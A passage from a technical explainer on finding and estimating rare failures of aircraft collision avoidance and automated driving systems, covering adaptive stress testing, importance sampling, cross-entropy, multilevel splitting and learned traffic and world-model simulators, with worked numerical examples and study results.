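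RTCA, a US organization that sets aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Lee and colleagues write that their results contributed to the certification case. They reported each category of failure to the developers during the work, and they describe most of the failures as very rare in operation. People made that judgment by inspecting the encounters, because the search does not compute how often they happen.

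### What "most likely" leaves out

Ranking two paths by density is reliable only if they contain the same number of disturbances. Suppose the disturbances are continuous turn rates, one per aircraft per second. Expressing them in degrees instead of radians divides a path's density by 57.3 for every turn rate in the path. Two paths of equal length keep their order because both densities shrink by the same factor. But with two aircraft, a 48-second path contains 24 more turn rates than a 36-second path, so the change of units shrinks its density by an extra factor of about 10⁴².

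The 48-second NMAC in the table of examples has 12 times the density of the 36-second one, but it is not necessarily the more likely encounter. The same problem can distort a single search, because each run stops at its first failure and failures can occur at different times. The problem does not arise for yes-or-no disturbances such as the toy gusts, because their likelihoods are true probabilities.

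The density also doesn't include how likely the starting situation is. One differential test produced an NMAC with a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, about 14 orders of magnitude above the altitude-swap encounter. But in that test an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, which Lee and colleagues say is very rare in operation. In another case, they could not tell how the aircraft would have reached the starting positions.

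Even with exact probabilities, the most likely failure can be unlike most failures. For example, a toy system can fail in either of the earlier ways: if the first five seconds all have gusts, or if at least six of the twenty seconds do. Its most likely failing path is five gusts followed by calm, with a probability of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The total failure probability is about 0.011, so that path accounts for only about one failure in 5,500, and fixing it would leave the risk almost unchanged. Lipkis and Agogino describe AST as finding the mode, or highest point, of the distribution of failures, and that point may hold very little of the total probability.

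Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that no other failure can be more likely than the most likely one, so its probability is an upper bound for each failure path. Bounding the total failure probability would require multiplying by the number of possible paths. For the toy flight, that is about a million times 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is useless as a bound because it is more than 1. The bound also assumes that the search found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the method can settle on a local one.

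A search also tends to return one kind of failure. Once it has found an NMAC, it gets a higher reward by making that NMAC more likely than by looking for a different one. The ten best paths from a single search are often variations on one encounter, which is why the 28 failures of ACAS X came from only 10 starting positions. Much of the variety in the ACAS X results came from the many starting positions that Lee and colleagues chose, so a tester who searches from a single starting position should expect much less variety.

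Lipkis and Agogino argue that a trained network can hold information about several kinds of failure because it has learned how to respond in many states. Running it repeatedly with some randomness may then produce different failures. They illustrate this with simple examples, but the result depends on whether training reached those states. Other researchers change the reward function so that it gives a higher reward for failures unlike those the search has already found.

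## Estimating the probability of failure with importance sampling

A directed search favors disturbances that lead to failure, so its share of failing runs, such as the 97 percent for ACAS sXu, is not the failure rate in real operation. Importance sampling also favors these disturbances but then corrects for the bias. For this correction, the tester has to know how often the sampling produces each path compared with real operation.

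Toy system A, for example, fails if a gust occurs in each of the first five seconds, which has probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. Suppose a tester raises the gust probability to 0.5 for those five seconds. One run in 32, or 3.1 percent, then fails. Each gust is five times as likely as it should be, so a failing run is 5⁵ = 3,125 times as likely as it should be. Dividing 3.1 percent by 3,125 gives the correct probability, 0.00001.

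### The estimator and its variance

Let d(x) again be the likelihood of a disturbance sequence x under the disturbance model. The tester draws x from a different distribution q(x), the proposal distribution. Let F(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = ∫ d(x) F(x) dx = ∫ q(x) × [d(x)/q(x)] × F(x) dx

The ratio w(x) = d(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The right-hand side is the average of w(x)F(x) over draws from q, so the tester estimates p from n runs as

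(1/n) × [w(x₁)F(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)F(xₙ)]

A safe run counts as zero and a failing run counts as its weight, which is 1/3,125 in the gust example. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the estimate is correct on average if q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under d. Some searches break this condition. Bayesian optimization, for instance, picks each input by a fixed rule, so it can never select the failing inputs that the rule skips, and weighting the sampled runs cannot correct for their absence.

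Let M be the average of w(x)²F(x) over draws from q. The variance of the estimate is (M − p²)/n, and its relative standard error is

√((M/p² − 1) / n)

If q equals d, every weight is 1 and M equals p, which gives the earlier formula for direct Monte Carlo. The ideal proposal, q(x) = d(x)F(x)/p, produces only failures, each in proportion to its true likelihood. Every weight then equals p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so the better methods only approximate it. Finding the single most likely failure is a different problem, and a proposal concentrated on that one path would be a poor choice for estimating p.

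### One failure region

Suppose a system has one disturbance, x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when x exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the proposal is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1, the weight is e^(m²/2 − mx) and M is e^(m²)Φ(−4 − m), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Center of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed for a 10 percent error |
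|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

A proposal centered at 4 needs about 7,000 times fewer runs than direct Monte Carlo. Centering it at 8 makes almost every run fail but loses nearly all of that benefit, so a high share of failures does not show that a proposal is good. Most real failures lie just above 4, where a proposal centered at 8 rarely samples, so the few runs that land there have far larger weights than the others. With 450 runs, the estimate would typically be dozens of times too low, and a single run would account for most of it.

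### A second failure region

If the system also fails when the disturbance is below −3.9, which has probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, the total failure probability is 8.0 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who knows only about the upper region again centers the proposal at 4. A run then falls below −3.9 with probability 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so 450 runs almost certainly contain no such case. The tester reports 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the true probability is 2.5 times that estimate and 15 standard errors above it.

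The estimate is still correct on average, because this proposal gives every input some probability. A run in the lower region has a weight of more than 10 billion, which makes up for all the runs that miss it. But only about one run in 700 trillion falls there, so no tester will ever see one.

The usual diagnostics show no problem. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the failing runs' weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 82, and the largest weight contributes only about 2 percent of the total. Repeating the experiment with new random numbers gives similar results. These checks would expose the proposal centered at 8, but not a failure region that the runs miss. Unless a run falls below −3.9, the data are the same whether or not the system fails there, so no statistic calculated from them can show whether it does.

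A partial check is to average the weights of all runs, including safe ones. The average should be 1, but with 450 runs from this proposal it is usually far lower, which indicates that the proposal leaves much of the disturbance model unexplored. But the average is also low when the unexplored part contains no failures.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". The paper estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It looks for a proposal that raises the probability of every harmful answer by a similar factor, which would keep the weights nearly equal.

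If the tester knows both regions, sampling from a mixture solves the problem. Half of the runs come from a normal distribution centered at 4 and half from one centered at −3.9, and the weights use the density of the whole mixture. About 470 runs then give a 10 percent error.

Adding a broad component to the proposal can help find an unknown failure region. Suppose 10 percent of the draws come from a normal distribution centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the rest from the proposal centered at 4. Of 450 runs, about seven fall below −3.9, and the chance that none does is less than 0.1 percent. The first estimate has a relative error of about 50 percent, but the tester now knows where to add another component. This works because a sixth of the broad draws fall in the lower region. But with hundreds of disturbances, widening all of their distributions at once mostly produces extreme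 paths with weights close to zero.

The extra component can also be the disturbance model d itself. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a "defensive mixture" to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the draws come from d, then q(x) is at least d(x)/10 and no weight can exceed 10, which makes a rigorous bound on p possible. But the mixture does little to help find a missed region. In the example, there is a 0.2 percent chance that any of the 45 draws from d would reach a missed region below −3.9.

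A tester can also restart the search for a proposal from different places. If each start has a 30 percent chance of ending in the lower region, ten starts all miss it about 3 percent of the time, but if the chance is 1 percent, they all miss it 90 percent of the time. Averaging the separate estimates gives the wrong answer. A proposal centered at 4 gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and one centered at −3.9 gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, and their average is half the true value. The tester can still take their disagreement as a sign that at least one proposal misses some failures, and combining the two into one mixture gives the right total.

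### The cross-entropy method

For a real system, the tester seldom knows where to center the proposal. Katz and colleagues note that choosing one can be difficult and that the cross-entropy method adapts it systematically. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe the method as adaptive importance sampling. It picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal:

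1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, which at first is the disturbance model or something close to it, and run the simulator on each.
2. Keep the elite, the share of runs with the lowest safety scores. Corso and colleagues report that this share is often between 1 and 20 percent. The highest elite score becomes the temporary failure threshold.
3. Refit the proposal to the elite, counting each run by its weight d(x)/q(x).
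4. Draw a new batch from the refitted proposal and repeat. The threshold falls from round to round, until it reaches the real one.
5. Draw a final batch and compute the weighted estimate of p.

For the system that fails only above 4, the score is 4 minus the disturbance, so the elite are the largest disturbances. With large batches, an elite share of 10 percent and a fixed width, the method needs three rounds:

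| Round | Center of the proposal | Elite disturbances exceed | New center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

In 2016, Kim and Kochenderfer used the method to estimate the failure probability of aircraft collision avoidance systems. Their study, like most later ones, used standard families of distributions, for which step 3 can be done with a simple formula.

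Later experiments showed that the cross-entropy method can miss some of the ways a system fails. Delecki and colleagues tested it on a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright while random torques push it. The pendulum can fall left or right, with a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the trained proposal pushed it in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the estimates averaged 54 percent too low and varied by only about 5 percentage points. None of the other three methods tested varied less, so a tester who chose the most consistent method would have picked the one that missed half of the failures. On a simulated aircraft collision avoidance system, the cross-entropy proposal likewise favored intruders from below and undersampled those from above.

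*Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) addresses the same tendency to settle in one place by fitting a mixture. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts from an improved cross-entropy method that replaces the elite cutoff with a smooth weighting, so that every run contributes. Its version begins with about 20 mixture components, deletes the redundant ones, and adds a heavy-tailed component whose share shrinks as the search proceeds. On their test problems, this version converged faster and more accurately than the improved method. The improved method stops adapting once a set of weights varies little enough, and a proposal that covers one region well can pass that check while missing another.

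Long paths cause a different problem. A path's weight is the product of one ratio per disturbance, so errors in the ratios multiply. If a proposal shifts every normal disturbance by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight over all runs is e^(T/4) for T disturbances, which is 148 for 20 disturbances and 5 × 10²¹ for 200. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, warn that this makes the cross-entropy method unreliable in some high-dimensional problems, and propose a variant that avoids the problem.

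Fitting the proposal is also harder. The F-16 problem that Delecki and colleagues use has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 in all. A single normal distribution over them has about 720,000 variances and covariances to estimate. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* uses a mixture whose components capture correlations in only a few directions. With ten directions, one component would need about 12,000 numbers to describe them.

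### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability without fitting a proposal distribution. It expresses that probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, each of which ordinary sampling can estimate. For the system that fails when the disturbance exceeds 4, one disturbance in ten exceeds 1.28, one in ten of those exceeds 2.33, one in ten of those exceeds 3.09, one in ten of those exceeds 3.72, and 32 percent of those exceed 4. The probability of failure is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

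The algorithm draws a batch of inputs from the disturbance model, keeps the 10% with the lowest safety scores, and sets a threshold at the highest score among them. It copies these inputs until the batch is full again and moves each copy by small random steps. It rejects steps that take a copy above the threshold and accepts the others in a way that preserves the disturbance model's probabilities. Then it lowers the threshold and repeats the process. Structural engineers call this method subset simulation, and researchers have also used it to estimate how often aircraft in a block of airspace come into conflict.

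If all the samples were independent, a 10 percent error would take about 3,800 runs at each of the five levels, or 19,000 in total, compared with 450 for a well-placed proposal and 3.2 million for direct Monte Carlo. The actual total is higher than 19,000 because copies of the same survivor resemble each other. According to Corso and colleagues, the method scales better to many disturbances than approaches that need an explicit distribution.

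Splitting can miss failure regions too. Suppose the score falls gradually toward one kind of failure, while another kind occupies a small pocket surrounded by high scores. Inputs near the pocket rank poorly in the early rounds, so the algorithm discards them before any of their copies reaches the pocket.

### Proposals that depend on the state

A proposal can also choose each disturbance according to what has happened so far in the run. Let P(s) be the chance of failure from state s, and let s′ be the state that disturbance x leads to. Corso and colleagues give the ideal choice:

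q(x | s) = d(x | s) × P(s′) / P(s)

Toy system B, for example, fails if at least six of twenty seconds have gusts. Its failure probability is 0.011 at the start and 0.035 after a gust in the first second. The ideal proposal therefore gives a gust in the first second a probability of 0.1 × 0.035/0.011, or about 0.31. If five gusts have occurred and one second is left, a gust in that second is certain. After the sixth gust, the gust probability returns to its original 0.1. Every run fails and has a weight equal to the original failure probability, 0.011.

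However, P(s) is the unknown probability being estimated, and it is now needed for every state. In 2010, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues computed it for aircraft conflicts by dynamic programming, working backward from the end of the encounter, which is practical only when there are few states. In the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), Corso approximated P(s) and sampled failures more efficiently than with ordinary importance sampling, but the size of the state space still limited the method.

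Delecki and colleagues replaced the table of states with a neural network. For each state, the network outputs the center and spread of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The algorithm maintains a set of paths. In each round, it draws a new path for each old one and accepts it with probability min(1, w′/w), where w and w′ are the old and new weights under a softened definition of failure. It then refits the network to the current set. The softened definition gives some weight to near-failures, because otherwise the algorithm would have almost nothing to learn from at first.

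The table gives the average error of the estimates and their spread over ten trials, in percent of the true value.

| Problem | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | +15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | +30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | +39 ± 88 | +63 ± 175 | +6 ± 10 |

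One normal distribution per step can cover both ways the pendulum falls because the distribution depends on the pendulum's state. The network learned to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right, so small random differences at the start decide the direction. The remaining average errors are too small to interpret because the "true" values are themselves estimates from 10 million direct runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain about 200 failures, which makes the estimate uncertain by 7 percent.

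Like the networks in adaptive stress testing, this method needs access to the simulator's state. With ACAS X, the visible positions and speeds of the aircraft may not determine the probability of failure, in which case the proposal distribution could only approximate the ideal one.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Cross-entropy and splitting rely on a score that measures how close a safe run came to failing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses only a pass or fail result for each run. One of the systems it tested was a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training runs, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, so there were too few falls to learn from.

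An agent fails often early in training, and the training records already contain the starting position and outcome of each run. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from a starting position x. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed.

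To estimate risk, they drew starting positions from a proposal q(x) proportional to d(x)√f(x), where d(x) is the probability density of starting at x and f(x) is the probability of failure from there. The square root appears because the same starting position can end in success or failure. The mean square M of the weighted outcomes is the integral of d(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q is proportional to d√f. A position that fails every time therefore gets ten times as many draws as an equally common one that fails once in a hundred, whereas a proposal proportional to d(x)f(x) would give it a hundred times as many.

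| Runs needed | Direct Monte Carlo | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| First failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Risk estimate, simulated driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Risk estimate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true value 95 percent of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the runs needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, and the total time by a factor of 61 once training the predictor is included. It cut the runs needed to estimate the risk by a factor of only 34, because an estimate has to cover all the important failures, while a search can stop at one.

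The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If the final agent fails in a new way, the predictor may rate the situations that cause the failure as safe, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low in that case. They argue that their proposal covered the failures well, because otherwise the variance would have been very large. But their evidence is that the estimate agreed with a reference value from 20 million direct runs. Without such a reference, the measured variance can be small even when the proposal misses failures, as in the example with two failure regions.

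They suggest also running direct Monte Carlo, with the same number of runs as importance sampling, and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the total number of runs, and it catches failures that importance sampling missed but that are common enough for direct Monte Carlo to find. Corso's thesis later extended the idea of reuse by transferring what was learned in one validation task to the next, which reduced the number of runs needed.

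### Surrogates and generative models

When each simulation is slow, a surrogate can help locate failures. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes building the proposal around the failure region that the surrogate predicts. Moss and colleagues also use a surrogate to choose their tests, then reweight them by likelihood. If the final estimate uses outcomes from the real simulator, an inaccurate surrogate mainly makes the estimate less efficient, but it can also cause the sampling to miss an entire failure region, as in falsification.

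Other recent methods train a generative model, such as a normalizing flow, to produce failures directly. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms simple random draws through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the tester can compute the density of every input the flow produces, which is needed to calculate the importance weights. Flows can fit curved failure regions that would take many normal distributions to cover.

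A single flow can still concentrate on one failure region. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) passes several normal distributions through one shared flow, and training rewards the components for moving apart. The method also draws 30 to 50 percent of the early samples from a very broad distribution and reduces that share to between 5 and 15 percent by the end. The failure threshold starts loose and tightens gradually, so the method needs no known failures to begin with.

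The recommended settings require at least 1,000 rounds of 100 runs, or 100,000 simulations, before the final estimate begins. With that many runs, direct Monte Carlo achieves a 10 percent error when p is one in a thousand, so the method is more efficient only for rarer failures. The final estimate draws from the learned mixture without the broad component. If training missed a failure region, the final runs will probably miss it too, and their standard error will not reflect the omission.

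Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an example through many small corrections, are another option. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used them, along with adaptive stress testing, to find failures of a commercial self-driving truck system where direct Monte Carlo found none.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects such models to importance sampling. Exponential tilting multiplies a density by a factor that grows exponentially with some quantity. For example, multiplying the standard normal density by e^(4x) and rescaling it gives the proposal centered at 4. DiffTilt tilts toward inputs for which a surrogate predicts low robustness, and the paper proves that this raises the share of failures if the surrogate ranks inputs well enough. The surrogate has no data for ranking inputs in a failure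 region that no run has reached.

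## Searching for failures of automated driving systems

In an aircraft encounter, the search usually controls one or two other aircraft. In one highway study, it controls the eight cars nearest the automated one. It chooses one of 33 maneuvers for each car every tenth of a second, so each step has more than a trillion possible combinations. Other drivers also react to the automated car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars don't respond to the tested car. The test needs a closed-loop simulation, in which the traffic responds.

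Driving systems also use camera images, which rain or low sun can degrade. Finding the resulting failures requires the simulator to render what the cameras would see, which slows every run.

Some crashes cannot be avoided. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo's cars never ran off the road or hit a fixed object, but did collide in difficult situations that other drivers created. Schwall and colleagues take this as a reminder that collision avoidance has limits on shared roads. A search that counts every collision as a failure will return many collisions like these.

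### Pedestrians at a crosswalk

The crosswalk tests by Koren and colleagues had this problem. They tested a simple rule rather than real driving software. The car drives at 25 miles per hour until a pedestrian steps into the road, then treats the nearest pedestrian as a vehicle to stop behind. It ignores anyone who has not yet reached the road. The car received positions and speeds with small errors added, instead of images.

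Adaptive stress testing found a collision in all three scenarios. In two of them, Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian and say that the collision does not show the designer what to improve. In the third, a pedestrian who started farther back crossed almost exactly as predicted by the disturbance model, and the car reacted too late because it had ignored the pedestrian until they reached the road. The remedy is to make the car respond to pedestrians before they reach the road.

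The useful failure was also the easiest to find, because the pedestrian barely departed from average behavior. Random testing would probably have found it too, but Koren and colleagues did not try it. The saving in simulator steps that they claim is for one version of adaptive stress testing over another.

The search finds a likely failure but doesn't estimate how often such failures happen. The failure's likelihood also depends on a crude disturbance model, in which pedestrians on average hold their course whatever the car does. Real pedestrians often stop when they see that a car isn't slowing down, so this collision's likelihood under the model is probably too high.

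### A failure rate from learned traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) aimed to estimate how often failures occur. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on Interstate 80 in California, and used the variation among these networks as a disturbance model for driving style. In each run, the tested car drove among five others on a two-kilometer stretch of that highway. They used the cross-entropy method to learn which starting positions, speeds and driving styles lead to danger.

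They tested two neural network drivers, one that relied mainly on lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) and one that also used rendered camera images. Runs with the second driver took about 15 times as long.

A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision (the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they were) fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. The output is therefore the probability of a crash or a very close call, not a crash rate. The choice of measure also affected which runs the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time from the center of the car, which gave sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions, and many of the dangerous runs were sideswipes.

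The paper claims a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over direct Monte Carlo and of 10P to 300P times over real-world testing, where P is the number of processors. The speed-up over Monte Carlo leaves out the computation needed to learn the proposal distribution, as the results for the lidar-based driver show. The speed-up over real-world testing largely reflects the speed of the simulator and the number of processors available.

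| Method | Runs in the final estimate | Dangerous runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 100,000 | 20 ± 14 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

With 100,000 runs each, the cross-entropy estimate has a smaller standard error than the direct Monte Carlo estimate. But learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for direct Monte Carlo, the standard error would have been about 5 per million, compared with 8.9 per million for cross-entropy. For the camera-based driver, learning took only 20,000 runs and the final estimate 50,000. The variance was about a sixth of that of direct Monte Carlo with 50,000 runs, so the cross-entropy method was more efficient there even when the learning runs are counted.

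### Complete driving software

Two of the same researchers then tested a commercial product, Comma AI's highway driver-assistance system openpilot. Like other driving software, openpilot has neural networks that interpret camera images, a planner, and a controller that steers and brakes. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) searched for its failures by varying the weather and the behavior of five other cars in runs of up to ten seconds.

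Openpilot's components normally run in parallel and exchange messages in an unpredictable order, so Norden and colleagues ran the control components in a fixed sequence to make their simulations repeatable. They also had to leave out the radar that most cars running Openpilot have, because the simulator had no model of one. A real car might therefore avoid some of the crashes they found.

One study used multilevel splitting to find failures, then trained a normalizing flow on them to generate more. About one run in 10,000 had a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, or one such event per 1,250 miles. The study's reference value came from 160,000 direct runs, which would contain about 16 such events at that rate, so the reference value is uncertain by about 25 percent.

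The variance of the final estimate was about a hundred times lower than with direct Monte Carlo. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because direct Monte Carlo used as many runs as splitting and the flow combined. Splitting alone reduced the variance by at most a factor of ten, and for dangerous events that occurred in more than about one run in a thousand, direct Monte Carlo was more efficient.

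The failures fell into four groups, defined by whether there was direct sunlight or rain and whether the difference in speed between the cars was small or large. The typical rain failure was about twice as likely as the typical sunlight failure. Openpilot's debugging output showed that, in one of the sunlight crashes, the perception network was blinded and correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. Its best estimate of that position had also shifted forward. The planner made a plan that was safe if the estimate was right but left no margin for the uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the one ahead.

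Norden and colleagues argue that testing either component alone could not have found this failure, since neither failed badly by itself. That is a strong reason to test complete software, even though simple planners need much less computation. The tests of Apollo and of a commercial self-driving truck, both described earlier, also used complete systems, but most searches with precise published failure rates have used simple planners.

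### Traffic that turns hostile at selected moments

Importance sampling becomes unreliable on long drives because every altered disturbance multiplies the weight by another factor. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by altering very few maneuvers. An unaltered maneuver contributes a factor of 1, so the weight depends only on the altered ones. The researchers justify altering so few by arguing that most serious crashes involve few vehicles for a short time. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5 percent of fatal traffic injuries happened in crashes of one or two vehicles.

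The background cars normally choose maneuvers with the frequencies recorded in naturalistic driving data from Michigan. In each one-second step, the method does the following:

1. For every possible maneuver of every nearby car, multiply its normal probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the automated car.
2. Add up these products for each car, and select the car with the highest total. If every total is zero, all cars drive normally.
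3. Draw the selected car's maneuver from a mixture of its normal distribution and one proportional to the products. All other cars drive normally.

Feng and colleagues tested two simple planners, one built from standard traffic rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. In hostile traffic, the reinforcement learning planner crashed in 4.6 percent of 400-meter tests, or about once every five miles. Reweighting these results gave a crash rate of one per 1.54 million miles.

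The estimated chance of a crash in step 1 comes from a stand-in planner, because the real one is a black box. But if the real system fails in a situation that the stand-in handles safely, the product is zero and the search never steers toward that failure. A short test would then probably miss it, as with the second failure region in the one-dimensional example.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability that the selected car would act aggressively. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. They therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data. In a preliminary experiment that only sought crashes, this removed 99.3 percent of time steps, and training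 then succeeded.

They also found that a network trained on the traffic it was generating provoked more and more crashes but gave too low an estimate of the crash rate. Training on traffic from a fixed distribution gave the correct rate.

The table gives the number of tests needed for a 90 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 30 percent. Direct testing needs about 30 crashes for this precision.

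| System and road | Normal traffic | Hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner, highway (2021) | 44 million | 87,000 | 500 |
| Learned planner, highway (2021) | 141 million | 23,000 | 6,000 |
| Simple planner, two-lane highway (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simple planner, 25 km highway trips (2023) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout simulation (2023) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
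| Real car, highway track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These speed-ups compare the numbers of tests needed in hostile and normal simulated traffic, and they exclude the training of the background cars. They are far larger than those of O'Kelly and colleagues partly because the crashes are much rarer, which makes direct Monte Carlo less efficient.

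The last two rows come from tests of a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware. The car drove on a real track while a computer added virtual traffic around it, so the tests cover real driving software and real vehicle motion. But the search varied only the other vehicles, not the weather, so it could not find failures like openpilot's in rain and sunlight.

The simulations provide the best evidence for the crash rates. For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in normal traffic. At the rate they report, these contain about 37 crashes, enough to check the reweighted rate to within about 16 percent, and the two rates agreed. The track results have no such check because nobody can drive 25 million tests on a track, so that number must be a calculation. If the hostile traffic failed to produce some common type of crash, the estimate from 156 tests would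 be too low, but the speed-up would still look just as large.

### Whether hostile traffic stays realistic

In the 2021 study, Feng and colleagues altered between 1.5 and 1.7 percent of the maneuvers of nearby cars and called these changes very sparse. That is about six alterations per mile, or one about every eight seconds at highway speed, so driving in this traffic is far more eventful for an automated car than driving in ordinary traffic.

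Implausible sequences of maneuvers do not invalidate the crash rate, because reweighting gives them very small weights. The rate is only as realistic as the model of normal traffic it is based on. Feng and colleagues checked that model by simulating about 20,000 kilometers of driving, and the distributions of speeds and gaps between cars closely matched those in the recordings.

Speeds and gaps describe everyday traffic, but crashes come from rare maneuvers. A model could match the distributions of both and still have drivers cut in too often or too abruptly. In the simulation, every lane change takes one second, which is faster than most people change lanes, and the cars choose their maneuvers independently of one another. The recordings cover only dry highways in daylight. Feng and colleagues compare their planners with human drivers, who have one accident per 479,000 highway miles, and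 conclude that the learned planner is safer. But the comparison favors the planner, because human accidents happen in all weather and include causes that the simulation lacks, such as misjudging what is on the road.

O'Kelly and colleagues used a limit instead of a measurement, allowing the search to shift the average of each of the 404 numbers that define a driving style by at most 0.01. The limit keeps the simulated drivers close to the learned ones, but it also excludes any failure that requires a more unusual driver.

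Many newer methods generate dangerous scenarios without computing weights, so the scenarios have to be plausible. *SaFeR* (2026) starts from a traffic model that builds each car's path from small units of movement, as a language model builds text from words. To make a scenario dangerous, it redraws the units of one nearby car, but only from those that are likely under the traffic model. The published comparison tests a planner, not complete driving software.

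A path can be implausible even if every step in it is plausible. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the usual move has a probability of 0.5 and the hostile one a probability of 0.2. Each hostile move is plausible on its own, but a path of 20 hostile moves is about 90 million times less likely than a path of 20 usual ones. To judge how much such a failure matters, a tester still needs the likelihood of the whole path.

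*ScenePilot* (2026) addresses unavoidable crashes by searching for scenarios in which some maneuver within the car's physical limits would prevent the crash but the tested software fails to find one. An earlier method, FREA, steers toward failures near the limit of what the tested software can handle. *ScenePilot* argues that this can exclude the most informative cases, because a crash the software cannot avoid may still be physically avoidable. In a search like the crosswalk one, *ScenePilot*'s criterion would remove the crashes that no maneuver could prevent. The criterion is also strict, because it counts a crash as avoidable even if the only way out was a swerve that no driver would have had reason to start in time.

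*AnchorDrive* (2026) uses a language model to play out a dangerous scenario, then a diffusion model to regenerate it, guided by anchor points. Like the two methods above, it is a form of falsification and does not estimate a failure rate.

### Learned simulators

Since 2025, companies have also been replacing the simulator itself with a neural network. Many earlier photorealistic simulators reconstruct a scene from recordings of a real drive. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that relying on recordings makes these simulators work poorly for new or fast-changing scenes. A generative world model instead produces the next sensor images from what has happened so far and what the car does, so it can continue a drive in ways that nobody recorded.

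Waymo announced its own version in February 2026. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, moving the other road users, or making the car drive differently. The examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

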